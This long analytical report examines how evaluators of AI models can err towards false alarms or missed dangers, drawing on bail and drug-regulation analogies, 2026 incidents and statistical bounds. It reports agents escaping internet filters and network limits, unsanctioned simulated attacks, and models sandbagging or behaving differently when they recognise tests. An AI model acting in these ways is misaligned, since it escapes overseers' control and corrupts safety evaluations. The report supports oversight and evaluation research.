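The lenient judge releases 20 more people than the strict one, and 8 more people miss court. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, then 12 of the extra 20 came to court, and the strict judge would have jailed them unnecessarily, at least as far as attendance was concerned. The section on release decisions described the same comparison between two evaluators, but courts actually assign cases this way.

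The researchers can also estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone. Each extra 10 releases adds 4 missed court dates, so continuing that trend to 100 releases gives 19. On that estimate, 12 of the strict judge's 30 jailed defendants would have missed court and 18 would have come. But the estimate for the last 10 releases goes beyond the evidence, because nobody saw what the 10 people jailed by the lenient judge would have done. The strict judge's false alarms could number anywhere from 12, if all 10 would have missed court, to 22, if all 10 would have come.

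Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, who named the selective labels problem, used differences in judges' strictness to test a computer program against them. In the example, the program would start with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and choose the 20 riskiest to jail. That would leave 70, as many as the strict judge released. If only 4 of those 70 had missed court, compared with the strict judge's 7, the program would have chosen better while being equally strict. The method leaves out everyone the lenient judge jailed, so it never has to guess how they would have behaved, but it also provides no information about people whom every judge would jail.

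Without that variation between judges, researchers have to fill in the missing outcomes themselves. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. It cites earlier work on legal appeals in which the choice of method substantially changed how the resulting models behaved.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses differences between New York City's judges to study two possible reforms. One would release every defendant, and the other would ask the strictest 90% of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. Estimates for the second should be more trustworthy because some judges already release defendants at that rate.

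Studies of this kind have found many mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule a program's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the program, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated the average risk of misconduct among all white and all Black defendants in New York City, including those whom judges had jailed. Differences in risk that ordinary comparisons miss explained less than a third of the gap in release rates between the two groups.

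That is good evidence that judges applied different standards to people of similar risk, but it can't show whether they were too strict with Black defendants or too lenient with white ones. To say that judges jail too many people overall, we have to decide how many missed court dates or crimes must be prevented to justify jailing one person who would have caused no trouble. People disagree about that even when they agree on the numbers.

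### Which of these exists for AI?

AI developers can be strict or lenient, somewhat like judges, but we can learn little about who was right by comparing their decisions. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, but each company was deciding about its own model, and the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Even if several groups test the same model, it gets only one release decision and one outcome. Courts also handle enough cases for chance differences between judges' caseloads to even out, while developers release only a few leading models each year.

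AI has no good equivalent of a second country where a withheld drug is on sale, because a developer that withholds a model usually withholds it everywhere. The American export controls on Claude Fable 5 might have allowed a comparison between people who could use the model and people who couldn't, but Anthropic shut it off for everyone. The nearest substitute is a rival's public model, as in the argument over Mythos Preview. But nobody can be as sure that two companies' models match as Wardell could be that a beta-blocker sold abroad was the same drug.

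Forced release has the weakest counterpart in AI. Outside testing of AI models is mostly voluntary, so nobody does what the Supreme Court did and moves every withheld model to a less restrictive setting regardless of how its developer judges the risk. The two graduates who copied GPT-2 in 2019 came close to forcing a release. Thieves who stole and published a model's weights would also force one, but with no equivalent of the staff in New York's ordinary hospitals.

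Releasing a withheld model late would tell us more about its abilities than the Baxstrom patients' late release told us about how dangerous they had originally been. The patients grew older in detention, so their behaviour in 1966 was poor evidence of what they would have done in 1956. A model's weights stay the same for as long as its developer keeps them, so testers could still check an old claim about what it could do, though they could not recreate the conditions into which it would have been released.

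## Which way are AI evaluators pushed in practice?

The FDA sped up its reviews once dying patients organised and drug companies began to pay for them, so even a regulator that fears approving a bad drug responds to people who want quick approval. AI evaluators also face pressure from both sides, and the balance depends on who employs them. No published study seems to have measured whether any group of evaluators leans towards false alarms or missed dangers. To do so, researchers would need to find out how dangerous a representative sample of models really is, including models that were withheld. The evidence so far consists of individual decisions, and the rest is inferred from who loses from each kind of mistake.

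This table contains only the inference:

| Evaluator | Who loses from a missed danger | Who loses from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The victims, then the company, often months later | The company, in lost sales, from the first day |
| Hired outside evaluator | The victims, and the evaluator if anyone traces the verdict to it | The developer at once, and the evaluator if the developer drops it |
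| Government institute | The public, then the officials who take the blame | The developer at once, then the officials to whose superiors it complains |
| Outside critic | The public; the critic loses little | The developer; the critic loses little |

The consequences of a false alarm usually come sooner than those of a missed danger, and they fall on whoever hires the evaluator or gives it access. This pushes evaluators toward clearing models. But a company can also benefit from an alarm, and an accident can quickly change which error it most wants to avoid.

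### Developers' own teams

A developer's testers work for the company that wants to sell the model. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days because the US government raised an alarm about it. A warning from Anthropic's own staff could have had the same effect.

Competition has also changed the rules these teams work under. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections its models need as they become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

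This is good evidence that competition affects what a developer will do about a danger, but weaker evidence about what testers will report. The change may even have made testers more willing to warn. Under the old pledge, a tester who found a model dangerous and its safeguards inadequate could have halted the company's development. Under the new policy, the same finding would disrupt Anthropic less, so staff have less reason to avoid making it. Six weeks after the change, Anthropic issued its warning about Mythos Preview. The model's abilities are probably the main reason, but the timing is consistent with testers having become more willing to warn.

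The clearest signs that evaluators are pushed towards clearing models come from safety reports that developers published in 2025. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, but did not explain why it judged that o3 could not yet do this or what score would have changed that judgement. Google DeepMind supported its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro's biological abilities with scores on six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 without explaining how its results led to that decision.

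Some teams also got lower scores from their models than they could have. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored an earlier Claude model at 0.21, while METR had scored the same model at 0.51, though Anthropic noted that the two figures were not directly comparable. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

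All of these faults make a model look safer than the evidence warrants. But critics picked the examples because they were bad, so the examples do not show how common such faults were. A rushed team can also underestimate a model without wanting any particular answer. In the same months, developers also made more cautious decisions. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections on the day it cleared Sonnet 4, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its precautionary "High" rating in July.

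### What incidents changed

After the attack on Hugging Face, developers began halting work they would probably have continued a few months earlier. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside groups and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

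OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the trigger came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models.

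On 27 June, by contrast, a monitoring tool flagged agents moving through OpenAI's network, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue. In both cases, twelve weeks apart, an agent had got past its limits and OpenAI's own staff had to decide whether that was serious, but they reached opposite decisions.

By September a mistake would also have been far more visible. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the leading AI companies (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Fear of blame is therefore a plausible reason for the change, but the dates also fit another explanation. OpenAI's staff had just watched their agents attack another company and learned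 what such a signal could lead to, which would have made them more careful even if nobody else had known.

These pauses were responses to models that escaped their limits, so we can learn less from them about how evaluators judge what a model can do. OpenAI did raise its rating of GPT-6 Astra to Critical during the same weeks, but Astra was also stronger than its predecessors.

Testers may not share their company's view either. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o in 2025, and their managers launched it anyway. In November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest internal models could not be released safely. If that is typical, a company's published verdict can lean towards release while its testers lean towards alarm, and outsiders usually see only the published verdict.

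### Does an alarm sell the model?

Critics suspect that a warning can be an advertisement, and Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 dispute gives them a good example. The account describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. It then warns that these "prodigious" abilities make the model attractive to criminals. A bank that wants to find its own flaws before criminals do would see both the claim and the warning as reasons to buy the model.

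Critics also argue that talk of danger leads to rules that hurt a developer's rivals. In July 2026 the US government was debating whether to restrict Chinese AI models, some of which anyone can download. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, argued that the push mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic. The news site SAN, in *Third AI leader out in a year*, reports that he called them a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition. His complaint concerned other companies' models, but a developer's warnings about its own models raise the same suspicion. Anthropic ended its Fable 5 post by calling for strong regulation of all leading developers, and large companies can usually bear regulation more easily than small ones.

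If the critics are right, the threshold calculation has to change, because it assumed that an alarm hurts whoever raises it, and a company that gets valuable publicity from an alarm benefits instead. Take the earlier figures for a world where missed dangers surface more often than false alarms, in which an exposed missed danger counts as a loss of 100. A benefit of only 0.4 would lower the threshold to zero, and the company would warn about every model.

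The developers can reply that their warnings are not a sales technique, because a company that wanted only publicity could have issued them without also restricting its products or reassigning staff. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it moved staff from other teams, doubling the number of people working on cyber safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a wider margin than in any earlier launch, and expected this to frustrate users.

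That is a fair answer to the claim that the warnings are *only* publicity, but it is less convincing as a measure of what the company gave up. A company loses little money by withholding a model if it has a slightly weaker one to sell instead, or lacks the computers to serve everyone who would want the withheld one. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an estimate of how much it lost or earned by raising an alarm.

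Anthropic also argued on both sides within three months. In April it warned that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell freely, and in June it argued that the government's alarm about Fable 5 was mistaken. Each position suited the company's business, but the two are consistent and could both be sincere, because Fable 5 had strong safeguards and Mythos Preview was a model for selected partners.

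We can't judge whether a warning is true from the motive behind it. Epoch AI's study of Mythos Preview found that the claim about exploit development held up, but the claim about finding flaws was doubtful. If either claim was exaggerated for publicity, it was the second, which was also harder for outsiders to check. One case doesn't establish a pattern, and a partner programme with $100 million in credits could have misled Anthropic as easily as anyone else.

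### Hired outside evaluators

An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, and the developer can choose not to invite it back. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluation firms, but AP notes that the companies can limit the firms' access and do without their evaluations. Evaluators therefore have a reason to avoid verdicts that annoy the developer.

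*Frontier AI Auditing* adds a second danger, that a developer could shop around for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. At present, contracts are usually one-offs, and the public rarely sees their terms. Readers of the developers' public reports can seldom tell whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

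The paper is partly first-hand testimony, because its many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all study or test AI models. These evaluators would also get more work if developers adopted the paper's proposals. A note in the paper warns that contributors may not agree with every claim. The paper describes the opportunity for bias but does not report how many verdicts developers have biased.

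Evaluators' published work looks more independent than their position would suggest. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation and contradicted OpenAI's explanation of why its agents had attacked. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and found that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, which casts some doubt on OpenAI's Critical rating.

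Irregular's case also shows that the wish to please a developer can push an evaluator towards finding danger. OpenAI had publicly rated Astra Critical, so an evaluator that wanted to please it might have looked for evidence to support that rating. The pressure is to agree with whatever the developer has already decided to announce. That is usually that the model is safe if it is about to go on sale, but it may be that the model is dangerous if the developer has chosen to restrict it.

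Both examples come from published work, though, so they can't show whether developers suppressed other reports or evaluators toned them down before release. Evaluators that disagree in public may also be those with other income or enough standing to risk losing a contract. The most direct way to check for this pressure would be to compare private drafts of these reports with the published versions, which nobody has done.

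### The American testing centre

On 5 May 2026 the American centre, then still called CAISI, announced new voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 evaluations so far, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The announcement also describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, so it was both testing the companies and keeping them on good terms with the government.

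Its staff could get into trouble from either direction. According to SAN, officials had already pushed out one director, Collin Burns, in April after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. His removal gave his successors a reason to worry about seeming close to a developer, though it had nothing to do with any verdict of his. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months.

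Meanwhile, the White House was deciding who should judge the most dangerous models. President Trump had planned to sign an order in May but withdrew it at the last moment, when technology executives were already at the White House for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, attributes the withdrawal to concerns that the order would make American AI less competitive.

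He signed a version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with these parts:

- Agencies build a classified set of tests for AI models' cyber abilities and decide how strong a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
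- Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
- Developers and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

Under the text of the order, the government's 30 days come before the developer's chosen partners see the model, although press and legal summaries often describe them only as a period before public release. The order also rules out any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

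The order makes mistakes in designation hard to see, whether they are false alarms or missed dangers. If the NSA wrongly designates a model, the tests that misled it are classified, and the order's confidentiality terms would limit what anyone could reveal. If it fails to designate a dangerous model, the public might learn of the danger from an attack but would probably not learn that the NSA had looked at the model. The NSA's officials are also further from the industry than CAISI's were, so they have less reason to fear a developer's complaint. But the scheme is voluntary, so developers might stop participating if the NSA designated models too freely. This is all inference from the order's text, because nobody outside has seen the process at work.

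Political pressure came from both sides at once. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the order was a win for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in testing. Sacks and other advisers warned that overzealous testing could slow releases and hinder innovation. OpenAI wanted the centre to keep its powers and get more money. Its support could mean that the centre tested well or that it was easy to deal with, since a developer may prefer a tester it knows to an unfamiliar security agency.

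In the week after the signing, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. They had earlier told it to take down the announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. Agencies finalised the testing framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), which weakened the original reason for the silence. But in November the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research, and AP reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. FedScoop covered one partial exception, a chemistry test called DualChem that Scale AI developed with the centre and published on its own in October.

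The framework also stayed secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about it and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce the key documents.

Critics told AP they feared that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president might bring it more influence and money. Neither group cited an altered finding. Officials did remove a director, stop the centre's reports and bring its staff closer to the White House, which would make muted findings easier to produce and harder to detect.

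Still, the best-known American verdict of the year was an alarm. The Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 within days of its release. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports in *Kényes pillanatban érte veszteség az Egyesült Államokat* (2026) that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners that same month at the government's request. Officials who feared only the industry's anger would have taken neither step. Anthropic's account suggests that the testers were less alarmed than these officials, since it says researchers at the Commerce Department's centre considered Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong.

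The dispute ended with Anthropic promising government officials earlier access to its most advanced models, its own technical staff to work alongside the government's testers, and a large share of computing power for their research. More time with a model should reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. But a tester that relies on the developer's staff and computers has more to lose by offending the developer.

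Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing, none of which the department processed. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by declaring that AI companies must report and fix such incidents, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, adds that the force called this a national security obligation but did not mention penalties. If companies comply, missed dangers will come to light more often. The duty would not expose false alarms, so it would push evaluators further towards warning.

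### Britain's AISI

The UK's AI Security Institute is in an easier position in some ways. It has a much bigger budget than the American centre, it publishes, and it does not try to impose requirements on developers, so nobody can blame it for keeping a model off the market. It could still be partly blamed for a disaster involving a model it had tested. On those facts alone, we would expect it to lean towards warning.

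AISI's weak point is access, because a developer can decline to hand over a model. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

The refusal did not last in OpenAI's case, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. AISI does not seem to have become timid either. Three days after Kelly's article, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation, and in December it reported that both Astra models had taken over its hardest network. It has also published evidence that weakens its own warnings, such as the gaps in that network's defences.

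This record is the best available evidence that an evaluator can depend on developers for access and still publish results that embarrass them. But outsiders see only the results AISI chose to publish, and they do not know what it agreed to in return for access to each model. If a developer withheld a model after a harsh report, AISI could not evaluate it, so the result would be a missing verdict rather than a biased one.

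### Outside critics

A commentator who accuses a developer of hype or recklessness usually has no contract or model access to lose. The accusation is also hard to refute, because outsiders cannot test a withheld model, and if a released model does no harm, the critic can attribute that to luck, safeguards or too little time having passed.

Critics are freer than the other evaluators to lean either way, and the theory of audience expectations suggests that they will lean towards what their followers expect. In 2026 they leaned both ways. Some thought Anthropic had exaggerated about Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 had similar test scores. Others thought OpenAI's agents had met the company's definition of Critical in the Hugging Face attack. At least one of the second group, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, pointed out the clause in OpenAI's policy that might prove him wrong, so critics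 do not always lean as far as they could.

Testing a model is harder and riskier for a critic than commenting on it, because it takes time, money and an account that the developer can close. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who probe AI systems in good faith, which suggests that some researchers worry about the consequences of testing. Because commenting is easier, public debate probably contains more commentary than it should.

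Some outsiders have access to the models and little to fear. Curl's maintainers tried Mythos Preview on their own code and reported that only one of its five findings was a real security flaw, and a minor one. Amazon's researchers had a more complicated interest, because Amazon sells Claude models through its cloud service. Their report of a weakness in Fable 5 set off a government alarm that may well have been false, and the shutdown took the model away from Amazon's own customers.

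## How could the hidden errors be brought to light?

Testers can find out whether a model has a dangerous capability without releasing it. For example, they can check in a laboratory whether GPT-6 Astra breaks into hardened systems. But laboratory tests can't show how much harm a release would do, such as whether Claude Mythos Preview would have caused a wave of attacks if Anthropic had sold it to everyone.

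A false alarm is a mistake about capability, so testers could check most of the hidden ones safely. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that nobody can watch an amateur build a bioweapon with AI, so testers might measure whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Hacking is easier to check because testers can attack copies of real software.

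Several measures could expose one or both kinds of error:

| Measure | Error it could expose | Who must agree | Does anyone do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting restricted models on fixed dates | False alarms | The developer | Occasional retests, apparently never on fixed dates |
| End dates for restrictions | False alarms | The developer or lawmakers | Not in the 2025 precautionary decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent |
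| Running the same task on public models | False alarms | Nobody, if the task is public | Yes, usually after a dispute has begun |
| Longer access for outside testers | Both | The developer | Yes, but often for only a few days |
| Opening access in steps | Both | The developer | Yes, from GPT-2 to the partner programmes of 2026 |
| Rerunning old clearances with better methods | Missed dangers | The developer, if testers need a version without safeguards | Occasionally, by researchers |
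| Rewards for finding missed abilities | Missed dangers | The developer | Mostly for getting round safeguards |
| Searching old test records | Mainly missed dangers | The developer | Yes, after accidents |
| Legal duties to report incidents | Missed dangers | Lawmakers | In California since January 2026 |

### Retesting restricted models

The careful evaluator described earlier judged 100 models and restricted 24, of which 8 were harmless. Suppose that a year later independent testers pick 6 of the 24 at random and examine them thoroughly with the safeguards off. On average they find 2 false alarms. Without the retest, the public record would show none. The alarmist, who wrongly flags 30% of safe models, restricts 40 models, and a random retest of 6 finds 3.6 false alarms on average. Scaling these averages up to all the restricted models gives the true totals of 8 false alarms for the careful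 evaluator and 24 for the alarmist.

The developer has to choose randomly which models to retest, because otherwise the results describe only the models it picked. Learning theorists recommend exploration for the same reason, and retesting is a way to explore without releasing anything. Liu, Molinari and Velez (*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, 2026) reach a similar conclusion about decisions such as bail and loans. They can calculate a single answer for an algorithm's accuracy and fairness if every kind of case has some chance of being observed and the recorded facts about a case account for whether its outcome is missing. Without those conditions, they usually get only a range.

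One round of retests could still mislead, because in about 23% of cases the 6 retests of the alarmist's models would by luck find no more false alarms than the 6 retests of the careful evaluator's models.

In reality there are far fewer than 100 models to learn from. The best-known models that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in 2026, or opened fully only to chosen partners, are Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and three versions of Astra. If testers examined all five and found two false alarms, the 95% interval for how often such warnings are false would run from 5% to 85%. Adding other companies' models would narrow the interval, but would mix results from evaluators with different habits.

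Retesting takes staff time, computing budget and a secure place to work, and the developer has to keep the old model working. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, which is a sensible precaution but makes a retest harder. Fixed dates for retests matter because a developer that can choose when to retest will tend to do it when it expects a convenient result. A retest can also support an alarm, as AISI's later test of Mythos Preview did.

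### How many failures does it take?

To expose a false alarm, testers have to show that a model lacks a capability. If the model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. This value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after 300 failures in a row, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

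Most demanding tests have far fewer attempts. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network 12 times. If a model failed all 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%.

Even a rate below 1% may not be low enough. A criminal who can try 300 times with a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success. Before testers choose the rate to rule out, they need to estimate how many attempts an attacker could make. Repeated attempts matter less if each failure sets off an alarm.

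Medical researchers call the 3/n formula the "rule of three" and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the bound to label how common a side effect is can overstate its frequency. AI evaluators could make the same mistake by treating twelve failures, which are consistent with a 22% success rate, as evidence that the rate is near 22%.

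*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, turns this reasoning into a formal test. The tester names a threshold rate in advance and claims that the capability is absent only if the results would be very unlikely at that rate or above it. This puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. The paper also describes a sequential version, in which the tester checks the evidence as it arrives and stops once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this version takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average.

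Testing for several dangers at once requires more attempts. An evaluator who checks ten capabilities, and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring any of them absent, can divide the 5% equally among them (a Bonferroni correction). For a 1% threshold, the evaluator then needs about 530 failures in a row on each capability, instead of about 300.

When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports that models lacked certain capabilities had too little data to support the accompanying policy claims. The models may well have lacked those capabilities, but the evaluators could have missed them, so readers should treat their absence as unproven.

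Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did similar arithmetic for eight public sets of test questions. Most of them measure how often a model gives harmful answers rather than what it can do, but the same arithmetic applies. Seven of the eight are large enough to make a clean result unlikely for a model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts, but none is large enough if the rate is 0.1%. At that lower rate, a model would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 prompts. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, had to assume these rates because developers publish few real ones.

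Kaur also defends clean results against critics who think they are worthless. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean answers, the chance that it is 1% falls from 50% to about 7%. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 answers lower the chance of the higher rate only to 44%. Clean results are therefore good evidence against common failures but not rare ones, and evaluators can work out how strong the evidence would be before running the test.

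These figures hold only if every attempt is independent. If testers write 520 prompts in families of ten similar questions, and answers within a family are slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), the prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound roughly doubles, from 0.6% to 1.1%. An expert who asks a model a hundred questions, each building on the last answer, has run one trial, because every question depends on the same strategy.

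Testers can learn more from a few good trials than from thousands of poor ones. Suppose an expert team draws out a capability 90% of the time when a model has it, and wrongly reports it 10% of the time when the model doesn't. If one campaign by that team finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that testers using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to lower the odds as much, if the model answered harmfully one time in a thousand at worst.

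To learn that the team succeeds 90% of the time, testers need a positive control, a run of the same procedure on a model already known to have the capability. Kaur reports that developers often build such models but almost never publish the success rate. Newer models can also serve as controls for older ones. Both Astra models took over AISI's Zero Energy network, so GPT-5.6 Sol didn't fail there because the task was impossible, though better tools might have helped it.

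### What the bound leaves out

The 3/n bound applies only to the model with the prompts, tools and computing budget used in the test. In the Naptime case, better software greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score. Thousands more attempts with the weaker set-up would only have measured the low score more precisely.

Medical reviewers have the same problem with side effects. When researchers report seeing no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. A trial of 3,000 people that never tested anyone's liver would not give a useful bound on the rate of liver damage.

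For AI models, the thoroughness of the search is usually the weaker part. The UK AISI thinks an argument that a model is incapable should include evidence that testers guarded against weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance by the model. It considers such an argument reasonable for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

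Models may also behave differently in tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic found internal signs that its models recognised a test in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the safety limit is 10%. If tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%, far above the limit. No number of extra attempts under the same conditions would reveal this.

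According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, this problem weakens some conclusions more than others. If a model does something dangerous in a test, testers still know that it can. A claim that the model does so below some rate is much more fragile, particularly for behaviour that a model could hide. A retester who finds nothing dangerous should therefore claim only that the model did not show the behaviour in a stated number of attempts with a stated method.

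### Other checks on an alarm

The easiest check is to run the same task on public models. Anthropic did this to defend Fable 5, and an evaluator could do it before raising an alarm. If older public models also succeed, the new model may add little danger. For a fair comparison, every model must get the same budget and tools. Outsiders also need the task to repeat the comparison. If publishing the task would help attackers, the developer could give it to an official tester instead.

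An end date makes the evaluator renew a warning or drop it. OpenAI could, for example, announce that the restriction on a model will lapse in a year unless it publishes new evidence. This leaves the job of justifying the restriction to the party that holds the evidence, and it takes little work when the case is still strong. But an automatic lapse could be disastrous if the evaluators forget to renew a restriction or don't have time to. Of the careful evaluator's 24 restrictions, 16 are justified, so letting them all lapse would release two dangerous models for every harmless one. A safer rule would use the end date to trigger an independent retest and a published decision, and would keep the restriction in place until then.

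Outside testers could uncover hidden errors if developers gave them enough time and a version of the model without safeguards. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy warns that stricter security will make access harder. A developer that fears theft has a reason to give fewer people access to its strongest model, the one whose evaluation results outsiders can least check. Testing on the developer's premises would reduce this conflict between security and access, but it would make the testers more dependent on the developer.

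California has begun to regulate outside auditors, which could eventually help expose hidden errors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors, and AB 1405 requires them to register from 2029 and bars those with conflicts of interest. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The registration rules also apply to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could approve those controls without testing whether the company's withheld model is dangerous.

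Newsom followed with an order on 18 September that considered placing credentialed auditors inside AI companies. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), state agencies had until 16 November to make recommendations on embedded auditors, mandatory verification and wider incident reporting. Embedded auditors could see the results for models that never reach the public, so embedding them would be the most useful of California's ideas for exposing false alarms.

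Opening access in steps is the only one of these measures that also tests predictions of harm. The developer gives the model to a few users, watches for a kind of misuse it named in advance, and admits more users if none occurs. If none of 300 users misuses the model in that way, the rule of three suggests that under 1% of *similar* users would. That is only mildly reassuring when a million people are waiting, since 1% of them is 10,000, and it is no evidence of how criminals would behave if the 300 were vetted security staff. Each step therefore has to include people somewhat less trusted than the last. The developer can reverse a step while the model stays on its servers, but not after publishing the weights.

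### Looking again at models that passed

Better tools can overturn a finding that a model is safe, so *Safety Cases* (2024) calls for a large margin of safety even for a model as weak as GPT-2. Testers should rerun the evaluations that models passed by a small margin.

Random retests are good at finding false alarms but bad at finding missed dangers. Only 4 of the careful evaluator's 76 released models are dangerous, so 6 random retests would find 0.3 missed dangers on average and would have a 71% chance of finding none. Testers would do better to start with the models that came closest to the threshold. If all 4 dangerous models were among the 12 closest, 6 random retests from those 12 would find 2 on average.

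Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what happens when there are too few tests. They place dangers on a scale of severity and give the tests a rate r of detecting abilities at each point on it. If r is constant, the chance of noticing that an AI model has gone a distance d past a threshold is 1 − e^(−rd). With r = 1, testers notice 63% of the time when the AI model is one unit past the threshold and 95% of the time when it is three units past. Doubling r above the threshold halves the distance at which testers reach a given chance of noticing. Adding easier tests, below the threshold, doesn't help. The analysis is theoretical and uses no data from real tests, but it shows why an evaluator should add harder tests before AI models reach the abilities those tests measure.

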